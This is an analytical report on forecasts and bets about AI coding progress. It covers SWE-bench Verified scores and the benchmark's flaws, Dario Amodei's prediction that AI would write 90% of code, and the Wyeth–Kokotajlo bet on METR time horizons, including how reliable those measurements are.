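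Cotra, who came third in the survey, answered a week before the o3 announcement. She overestimated nearly every benchmark score and underestimated revenue, which she put at about $17 billion. She remarked that this was the reverse of the usual warning that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be. Revenue covers everything the companies sell, so it doesn't show how well their models program. But revenue above her forecast counts against the idea that benchmark scores were outpacing what customers would pay for.

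### AI 2027 and its 85%

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast in a footnote, quoted in *Checking in on AI-2027*, that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's forecasts and called progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow". It gave the starting score as 72% and had expected a gain of 13 points within a few months, but the actual gain was 2.5 points.

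That makes the forecast look worse than it probably was. The 72% appears to be o3's score, which Lifland, who worked on both projects, and his co-organisers had excluded from the survey because it came from five attempts. Single-attempt scores rose from 62% in December 2024 to 74.5% by the middle of 2025, which is not slow. The footnote also didn't specify how many attempts an agent could have, and OpenAI's codex-1 had scored about 84% with eight, so a generous judge could have called the forecast nearly right.

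Across all its measurable predictions for 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as its scenario predicted. This figure averages over categories such as computing power, revenue and benchmarks. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of those were about computing power, and the graders didn't want one subject to dominate. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

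The graders then used the 65% to adjust the rest of the scenario. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At the slower pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing power and research staff also slowed. The benchmark miss was only one of the inputs to this adjustment, and the graders expected to remain unsure, even after seeing the results for 2026, whether the scenario's main event would begin in 2027.

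### Would maintainers merge the fixes?

In the hypothetical bet at the start of this report, Ben could object that a maintainer would have rejected half of the agent's fixes. METR tested almost exactly this objection on SWE-bench Verified.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests that AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released in the second half of 2025. Nearly all the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub as they would in their normal work, accepting each one or asking for changes, without being told who or what had written it.

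Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with themselves, so METR also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had already merged all of them, but the maintainers in the study accepted only 68%. METR treated that rate as the highest a model could be expected to reach and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. For example, if the maintainers would merge a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%.

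After the adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 points lower under maintainer review than under the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or didn't properly fix the issue.

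It is harder to tell whether the gap was growing. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than maintainer scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available on release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. This matters for bets because the benchmark could still measure the trend if it overstated the level by a constant amount, but not if the gap was widening.

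The maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally require, and this favoured the AI models. But each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The human fixes were old, and the reviewers may have recognised some of them. The study did not include Claude Opus 4.5, whose score of 80.9% decided the survey question.

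Ben's objection would therefore have been about right for the agents of 2024 and 2025. It would not have shown that Ana was wrong about the trend, because the models were improving by either measure.

### The benchmark in 2026

OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three problems, but the description mentions only one.

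This may answer Epoch AI's puzzle. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark (about 82 tasks), so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%, not far above Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%.

But by September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had exceeded the supposed 84% ceiling, scoring 97.0% on *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard run by the model-testing company Vals AI. It failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. Perhaps the reviewers were too pessimistic, and a good enough model can often guess what the tests require. Alternatively, the model may have already seen the answers.

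OpenAI found evidence of this second problem, known as contamination. The tasks and their original fixes are public, and companies train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes. When OpenAI prompted models from three companies to repeat what they remembered, all three reproduced details of some fixes word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

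Nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of the rise from 81% to 97% came from better programming. Vals AI has stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models because the top scores no longer distinguish them, and Epoch AI now labels its page on the benchmark "Flawed".

Even on a sound benchmark, a model's score can vary with its harness, the program that passes it instructions and runs its commands. Companies often build their own harnesses, while Vals AI uses the same simple one for nearly every model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% in Vals AI's test. The outcome of a bet on whether any model would reach 80% by the end of 2025 could therefore have depended on whether its terms accepted Anthropic's own, higher score.

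Switching benchmarks didn't solve the problem for long. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the tasks had tests that an incomplete fix could pass, which inflates scores.

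### Betting on who comes first

In some cash markets that use a coding benchmark, people bet on which company will rank first rather than on a score. CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2025) lists one such contract, certified in March 2025, about which company will have the best coding model on a given date.

A market on the same subject, on Accrue's *Which company will have the best AI model for coding* page, drew $4.4 million in trading. It paid out on the company whose model had the highest "coding average" on the website LiveBench at noon in New York on 31 December 2025, with ties broken by alphabetical order of company name. OpenAI won, but Anthropic had the best score on SWE-bench Verified that day, so which company had the "best coding model" depended on the benchmark.

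The contract for the end of 2026 also relies on LiveBench. Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* page shows Anthropic at 59%, OpenAI at 28% and Google at 13%. Its rules bar anyone with confidential information from trading, which matters when a company's staff know what it is about to release. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported that AI companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on what they knew.

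A price of 59% on Anthropic doesn't indicate how good coding agents will be. OpenAI would still have won the 2025 market if every model on LiveBench had scored half as much, and a trader who expected AI progress to stop could have backed the same company as one who expected it to speed up. The margin between companies can also be very small. On Vals AI's final table for SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 is ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 97.0% to 96.4%, a difference of three tasks out of 500.

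## The prediction that AI would write 90% of code within six months

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This was one of the best-known coding forecasts of the year, but it was less clearly defined than a forecast of a benchmark score, which refers to a fixed set of tasks. Critics judged that the prediction had failed and Amodei later called it "absolutely true", partly because he and his critics were counting different things.

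### What Amodei said

Amodei made the prediction at a Council on Foreign Relations event, transcribed as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. His host had asked whether AI would let people do more at work or leave everyone idle and living on a universal basic income. Amodei took programming as his example. He said we were not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and he thought "we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, AI might be writing "essentially all of the code".

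He immediately added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, make the main design decisions, make the code work with other people's code and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they still had to do these tasks, though he thought it would eventually take those over too. So he was not predicting that 90% of programmers would be out of work by September.

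Amodei made this prediction publicly but without a stake, and he named no judge, source of evidence or way of measuring the share. He didn't give a probability either, although earlier in the conversation he had given a 70 or 80% probability to a much bigger claim, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years.

Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, came closest to opposing the prediction. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, quotes him telling an audience that same week that the share would be "more like 20-30%". Krishna gave no date, and his figure was close to the share at Google, where AI was already producing more than 25% of new code.

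### Ninety per cent of what?

Fore reported the forecast as covering "all the code produced", which fits Amodei's words and the question about jobs in general. Others thought he meant code at Anthropic, because he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding". The wider reading seems more natural, but the narrower one is easier to check. It is also more favorable to Amodei, because a company that makes a coding agent has every reason to use it.

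Either way, someone has to decide what to count. They could count only the lines of code that a project merges, or every line that anyone generates, including scripts that a programmer runs once and deletes. They could also measure the work itself, by the time it would take people to do it.

These can give very different answers for the same month. In an invented example, Dana is a programmer who works 160 hours a month.

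| Dana's month | Lines merged | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine code | 3,000, all by AI | 60 | 20 |
| Difficult code | 1,000, all by Dana | 60 | 60 |
| Design and meetings | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Extra tests and small tools | 6,000, all by AI | 0 (Dana would not write them) | 40 |

AI wrote 9,000 of the 10,000 merged lines, or 90%. But it cut the work Dana would have done anyway from 160 hours to 120, a saving of only a quarter. She spent the other 40 hours instructing the AI and checking its work on extras she would never have written by hand. If she had skipped the extras, AI's share would have fallen to 3,000 of 4,000 lines, or 75%, with the same time saved. If the AI had also written 10,000 lines of throwaway scripts, its share of all generated lines would have been 19,000 of 20,000, or 95%.

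### The first gradings

In early September 2025, a few days before the six months were up, The Information ran a column on why the prediction had not come true. The publication had asked Anthropic's own model, Claude, which gave Amodei an F. Claude cited industry surveys and estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code, but only 20–25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence for the exact numbers, but both estimates are so far below 90% that they would have to be badly wrong for the prediction to be true on the wide reading.

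The column also quoted Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs an AI start-up. He would not have been surprised if AI was writing, or had "initially drafted," 90% of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see, but he thought the share was much lower for the code behind it. It is also unclear whether code should count as AI-written when an AI drafts it, since a person may then rewrite much of it.

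That month, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He complained that people thought his forecast had failed because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. In an interview about a month later, he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was now writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams", but "not uniformly".

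That answer weakens the claim considerably. If half of a company's code comes from teams where AI writes 90%, and the other half from teams where it writes 30%, the company's average is 60%. News stories nevertheless reported the 90% figure as true of Anthropic as a whole.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, collected these remarks in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a little over seven months after the prediction. He judged the prediction on the narrow reading, which he called the charitable one, and still thought it had probably failed. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if it included all code that was at all useful, even single-use scripts.

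Greenblatt excluded code that models generate during training, and probably one-off scripts that nobody merges. He included extra code that people would not otherwise have got round to, as long as it was the sort of thing they might have written. Dana's 6,000 extra lines would all count, so even his stricter measure could reach 90% without saving much time. He guessed that a 90% share at Anthropic would make engineers less than twice as productive.

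His 50% came partly from private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders couldn't check it. But he had less reason than Amodei to want a high number, and he asked Anthropic to publish an official figure and explain its method.

Greenblatt also estimated how wrong Amodei had been. He took "three to six months" to mean roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for a miss, which is what happened. He guessed that his own forecast would have beaten this by "a little over 1 bit". One bit is a factor of two in the probability given to the outcome, so he would have had to give a miss just over 70%. He could only guess because he had expected a miss but had not written down a full forecast in March. He now estimated that AI would reach 90% 9 to 15 months after the original prediction, between December 2025 and June 2026.

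### Nearly all, 80% or 90%

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that he had not edited any code by hand for more than two months. He had submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude, and he put the share across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%". *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70–90%, and the share of Claude Code's own code at about 90%. Cherny's team was building the tool and using it all day, so his experience was probably a poor guide to everyone else's.

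Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* explains some of the confusion. According to the company's internal figures, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026. A footnote explains that Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code. The Decoder's headline about the report used "over 90%", while The Next Web's was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

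The lower figure may understate Claude's share. Anthropic's method for tracing lines to Claude missed some, and the lines not traced to Claude included code that other software had generated automatically. Suppose that, of every 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 82, other software generated 10 and people typed 8. Claude then wrote 82% of all lines but 91% of the lines written by a person or an AI (82 / 90).

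Anthropic also reported that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which suggests that the remainder was not mostly typed by hand. If as much as 20% of the merged code did not come from Claude, the non-Claude code would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024 (8 × 0.2). It is hard to believe that engineers were typing more code than before while some of their colleagues had stopped writing code by hand altogether.

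In November 2026, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for selling its shares to the public. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic stated in the filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September. A "contribution" could be a line or a whole change, so this may not be quite the same measure as in May. But a company-wide figure in a formal document is much closer to what Greenblatt had asked for than a remark on stage.

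Figures for the rest of the industry are older and much lower. Nolan reports that AI wrote about 30% of code at Microsoft in April 2025 and a similar share at Salesforce. She also cites a January 2026 study in *Science*, which found that AI had written about 29% of Python functions on GitHub in the United States and a smaller share in other countries.

More recent evidence is indirect. GitHub recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's May figures, but 275 million a week by mid-2026, or about 14 billion a year. If the entire increase came from AI, AI would account for at least 13 of every 14 commits, or 93%. But some of the increase may have come from simpler automatic programs, a commit can contain one line or thousands, and a lot of commercial code isn't on GitHub. So the wide reading might have come true by mid-2026, but this evidence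 can't establish it.

### Which readings came true

| Reading | Autumn 2025 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All code in the world | Far below 90% | Unclear |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | About half | Over 80% in May 2026, probably over 90% by September |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Possibly near 90% | 90% or more by mid-2026 |
| Programmers' work | Far below 90% | Still below 90% |

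Amodei's deadline passed in September 2025, and his prediction was wrong on every reading except possibly the third. That reading is hard to defend, because few people who hear that AI writes 90% of the code would think of throwaway scripts. AI's share is also easiest to raise on that reading, since generating worthless code costs almost nothing.

The fourth reading matters most for jobs, which his host had asked about. But Amodei had listed the parts of a programmer's work that AI would not yet be doing, so it would be unfair to hold him to that reading.

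The twelve-month part of the prediction is harder to grade. Two months before its deadline, Anthropic's spokesperson put the figure at 70–90%, which isn't "essentially all". But Amodei had said only that this "may" happen and gave no probability, so almost any outcome is compatible with his claim.

### What a bet would have needed

In March 2025, Amodei and a sceptic could have bet on whether AI would write at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code during September 2025, excluding files that other software generates. This wording specifies whose code counts, what to count and when. It also applies to the company-wide average, so reaching 90% "on many teams" would not have been enough.

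The two bettors would still have needed a rule for counting lines that an AI drafts and a person then changes. Evidence would have been a bigger problem, because only Anthropic had the data and Amodei ran Anthropic. The sceptic would have wanted an outside auditor, or at least a published count with its method. They would also have needed to agree on odds, which would have forced Amodei to put a number on his confidence.

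On Greenblatt's estimate, Amodei would have lost this bet clearly. A bet against Krishna's forecast would have been much closer. Halfway between 25%, the middle of Krishna's range, and Amodei's 90% is 57.5%. With about half of merged lines coming from Claude in October 2025, Krishna would have won narrowly. If the same bet had run until May 2026, Amodei would have won easily. (Krishna was talking about code in general, where his number held up better.)

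Scoring the prediction only as wrong leaves out how much had changed by the deadline. Before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged lines. Amodei would have lost the 90% bet whether the share in September was 5% or 50%, but only 50% should have worried someone who had expected AI to level off. Bettors can keep this information by recording the actual share at the deadline as well as who won.

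By September 2026, AI's share of code at Anthropic had apparently passed 90%. Amodei had predicted that this would take three to six months, but it probably took 14 to 18, at least twice his upper limit. He was right about where Anthropic was heading but too optimistic about the speed. Greenblatt's revised range of 9 to 15 months was much closer, although perhaps still a little early.

The forecast was mainly about a date, so being late is a real error. An employer who planned for AI to write 90% of code by September 2025 would have planned badly, even though the company that made the forecast reached that level a year later. In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the underlying technology had developed about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast about a decade, but it is two to four times the six months this forecast covered.

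### Software engineering from start to finish

Amodei made a stronger forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to Nolan, he said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. This forecast also had no stake or judge, but it avoids the problem with counting lines because it includes the design and checking that he had left to people in March 2025. The twelve months end in January 2027.

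The best evidence so far is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. One of its measures is how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", which means it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervises. The highest level requires no human involvement.

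In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of this work and did none of it fully on its own. It was a collaborator or more in at least 90% of the work. Claude wrote about 90% of the code at around the same time, so the code share alone would greatly overstate how much of the job it could take over. Hours worked are misleading in the same way. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August, or 86% of the total. They also found that human attention had become the bottleneck, since even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

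On these figures, AI was not doing most of the work from start to finish by August, even at one of the companies that use it most. But the share that Claude led had risen from under 1% in February to about 26%. The odds grew at least 35-fold in those six months, from less than 1/99 to about 26/74, and less than a further threefold rise would bring the share to 50%. If the share kept following an S-curve at that pace, it would have passed 50% by October. Growth may well have slowed, because the easier tasks probably went first and Anthropic reports that Claude is still much weaker at choosing what to work on.

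The measure also doesn't exactly match the forecast. It covers research as well as software engineering, and Claude may lead a larger share of the engineering. In May, for instance, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of coding sessions on Anthropic's most open-ended problems, as judged by another copy of Claude, up from about 26% six months earlier. But Amodei was talking about the whole industry, and most software companies are probably behind Anthropic. The August figure is 26% and rising quickly if "from start to finish" allows a person to supervise, and zero otherwise.

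## A bet that the length of tasks AI can do would stop growing

Amodei didn't say who would judge his prediction of 90% or what evidence they would use. In the same spring, two writers on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, made a bet that an outside group's figures could settle. Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal AI agents, bet that METR's 50% time horizon would level off before it reached 8 hours. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, bet that it would keep growing. Kokotajlo won early in 2026, when METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was well above 8 hours.

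Their larger disagreement was about when AI would program better than any human. Kokotajlo expected this by 2030 and gave it a 50% chance by mid-2028, while Wyeth didn't expect it before 2030. Kokotajlo asked for a bet that would resolve before 2027, and suggested betting on whether the longest time horizon, then about an hour, would at least quadruple within a year. Wyeth expected that it wouldn't, but found it hard to picture a four-hour programming task that nobody could do in one hour. He was more confident that it wouldn't grow 16-fold in two years. Their bet set the threshold at 8 hours, which is about three doublings, halfway between the two doublings in the first proposal and the four in the second.

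Another LessWrong user, who offered to bet on Kokotajlo's side, gave the deadline as 2027. That deadline made the bet a fair test of METR's published trend. The length of tasks the best models could do had been doubling about every seven months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about one hour in February 2025. Three more doublings, to about eight hours, would take 21 months, until November 2026. Kokotajlo would therefore win the bet against Wyeth unless the trend slowed.

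Kokotajlo said beforehand that he would expect advanced AI significantly later if horizons stopped keeping up with the trend, and Wyeth said that he would become very worried that AGI was near if the trend continued.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure to express benchmark results in terms of human ability. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. If several people succeed, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For some tasks, METR has only an estimate of the human time.

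The tasks range from a few seconds to many hours. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of a very short task in which the AI chooses from a few file names the file most likely to contain a password. GPT-2, a model from 2019, could do it.

Next, an AI model attempts the same tasks, and METR records which ones it completes. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones. One way to write it is

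*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ),

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2 for any value of *k*. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of *t*, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from four to eight.

Suppose a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, while the task length doubles four times. The odds therefore halve with each doubling, so *k* is 1. They are 2:1 at one hour and even at two hours, so the 50% horizon is two hours. METR does the same with all the tasks at once, choosing the *h* and *k* that best match the results.

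If a newer model still completes 80% of half-hour tasks but now completes 50% of 8-hour tasks, its 50% horizon has quadrupled to 8 hours. Its 80% horizon is still half an hour, and it is no more reliable on short tasks. Similarly, in late 2025, the 50% horizon rose from about 2.9 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon stayed at around half an hour. Anyone who had bet on the 80% horizon would have seen a result much more like Wyeth's plateau.

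But the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. In a note on the limits of the method, one of the paper's main authors at METR explains that the curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom can't be fitted separately. Getting better at very long tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve and lower a model's 80% horizon.

According to the same note, a horizon of five hours refers to the amount of human work that an AI can replace half the time. It is often misread as how long an AI can work alone, but the AI usually does the work much faster than a person would. People also can't hand over every task shorter than five hours, because some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

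### Why Wyeth expected a plateau

In *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, Wyeth praised METR's work but objected to what people were concluding from it. He thought the most serious problem was probably that the trend line had few points on it. He also thought the line mixed two kinds of model. Ordinary language models seemed to have stalled at tasks of a few minutes around 2023, and the later growth came from reasoning models. If that was a one-off gain, there was less reason to expect the line to stay straight.

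A reader replied that the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not reasoning models, had reached 18 and 28 minutes, compared with 9 for GPT-4o. Wyeth found this interesting but thought these models were still improving more slowly than the reasoning models. His point was reasonable, but the length of tasks a model can do is still growing even if it doubles more slowly.

He gave a more direct reason for the bet in a later comment, saying he suspected that much of the recent progress was an illusion because companies were fitting their models to benchmarks and some answers might have leaked into the training data. He trusted METR to be good enough at its job for this to show up before the 8-hour mark. He also thought that longer tasks would require an AI to build a detailed understanding of the problem, which he didn't think current models could do. Another user in the discussion described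 him as expecting a stall between 4 and 16 hours.

That user agreed with Wyeth that AGI was not close, but doubted that METR's tasks would reveal this and so would have bet against Wyeth. The user argued that a person may need to work out a new understanding of a long task, whereas a model may be able to retrieve a stored template of the solution. Models' horizons on METR's tasks could then pass 8 hours even if the models still could not do a software engineer's day of work.

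Kokotajlo's own forecast did not rely on METR's graph. He and his co-authors had nearly finished *AI 2027* when the graph appeared, and he recalled being slightly relieved because the trend was slower than he had feared.

### From two hours to twelve

For several months, Wyeth had some reason for hope. tdko posted METR's new measurements in *tdko's shortform* as they came out, and other users discussed them in the comments. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 1 hour 53 minutes that autumn. A commenter who appears to be Wyeth called this the flattening he had predicted, but added that one data point could soon prove wrong.

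METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, at 4 hours 49 minutes. "Well, guess I was wrong," Wyeth wrote, adding that he would probably lose to Kokotajlo. The estimate was still well below 8 hours, but less than one doubling below it. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, a model would reach 8 hours in about five months, and the deadline was more than a year away.

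Claude Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold sooner than that. Before METR published its result, respondents to a small Twitter poll guessed 7.9 hours on average, just below the threshold. METR's first estimate was 14.5 hours. According to tdko, METR then found a problem in its modelling and corrected the estimate to 12 hours. Either figure was high enough to settle the bet.

Wyeth wrote that Kokotajlo had "easily won" and asked where to send the money. Kokotajlo asked him to give it to GiveDirectly, a charity that makes cash payments to people in poverty, and to send a picture of the receipt. Wyeth had known for a couple of months that he would probably lose, but the size of the jump surprised him. He now thought it more likely than not that AGI would arrive very soon, and planned to change his research and career accordingly. He added an edit to his 2025 post saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

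Wyeth changed his mind in the direction he had said he would, but he wrote that METR's measure was not the only reason, or even the main one. The bet doesn't show how far a single horizon estimate would have moved him if he had seen no other progress.

### How precise the estimates were

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how the group changed its measure partway through the bet. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, revised or removed some of the old tasks, and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives estimates in hours, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

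| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.9 (0.5–1.6) | 1.0 (0.5–1.8) |
| o3 | 1.6 (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 (1.8–21) | 5.3 (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 14.5, corrected to 12 (5.3–66) |

METR's interval for Opus 4.6 includes 8 hours, so the true horizon could have been shorter than that. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the lower half of the interval implies roughly a one in six chance that it was. The same method gives about a one in six chance that Opus 4.5 was already above 8 hours when Wyeth only expected to lose.

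The intervals are wide because the suite had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* reports that the first suite had 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during most of 2025. One extra success raises a model's score in that range by 7 percentage points, and the score of a model whose true success rate is 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. The post also notes that the tasks between two and four hours were mostly cybersecurity exercises. A company could therefore lengthen its model's measured horizon by training on such exercises. Wyeth had expected METR to expose this kind of benchmark-fitting.

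METR had even less data on tasks longer than 8 hours. Version 1.1 increased the number of these tasks from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. If the estimated times were all 50% too long, the 12-hour horizon measured for Opus 4.6 would really be about 8 hours. After GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt warned in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that METR's suite might not accurately measure horizons longer than about 8 hours, which is close to the threshold the bettors chose.

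The software used to run the models also affected the measured horizons. METR switched to a new program and tested five models on the old tasks with both programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with one program and 164 with the other, a difference of about a third, although Opus 4.5's was slightly shorter with the new program. METR attributes most of the changes in version 1.1 to the new tasks and to chance.

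None of these changes altered the winner of this bet, but they easily could have. The later modelling correction cut Opus 4.6's estimate by about 17%. If the first estimate had been 9 hours, the corrected one would have been about 7.5, and Wyeth and Kokotajlo would have had to decide whether the bet was still settled.

Some critics questioned the curve used in the calculation, which assumes that a model succeeds less often as tasks get longer. LessWrong users noticed that Opus 4.5 had completed about a quarter of the tasks between two and four hours long, but about half of those between four and sixteen. The time tasks take humans was evidently not a very good guide to how hard they were for Claude. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a reader suspected that unexpected failures on tasks far shorter than the horizon were affecting the estimate for Claude.

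The fitted horizon can also become implausibly long. Suppose a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 75% of 8-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall only from 4 to 1 to 3 to 1 over four doublings of task length, and at that rate it would take about another 15 doublings for them to become even. The formula then gives a 50% horizon of more than 300,000 hours, or about 160 working years, for a model that still fails one half-hour task in five. The suite has no tasks long enough to check that number. METR's note accepts a related argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, which means growth would eventually have to become faster than exponential.

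### What survives the errors

The long-run trend is much more certain than any one model's score. GPT-2's horizon of a second or two and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's of an hour are about 11 doublings apart, and an error of a factor of two at one end would change that count by only one. According to METR's note, GPT-2's horizon could be half a second or three seconds without changing the slope much. Its author stands by the slope but not the exact figure for any model, and thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

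The bet covered only three doublings, from one hour to eight, so an error of a factor of two is as large as one of the three doublings. The estimated growth rate is also less certain over short periods. Changing the task suite left the estimated doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, but shortened the estimate since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

Still, the evidence against a plateau was stronger than the evidence that Opus 4.6 had passed 8 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour. Opus 4.6 came out roughly a year later, by which time one doubling every seven months would have raised the horizon to 3.3 hours. The bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours, which would still mean a doubling about every five months, and the central estimate of 12 hours implies one every 3.3 months. These rates ignore the error in Claude 3.7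 Sonnet's horizon, some of which cancels out because both models attempted many of the same tasks. Wyeth might conceivably have been unlucky to lose so early, but the horizon had clearly not levelled off at two or three hours.

### One model above the line

Kokotajlo could win on any day that METR published a high enough estimate, whereas Wyeth had to wait until the deadline. A record can also only go up. Suppose that AI had stopped improving at 5.3 hours, and that METR's estimates were about as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.5. Each new model at that level would then have roughly a one in six chance of scoring above 8 hours by luck. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of six models crossed the line would be 1 − (5/6)⁶, or 67%. The real chance would be lower, because METR gives every model the same tasks and the errors tend to go in the same direction.

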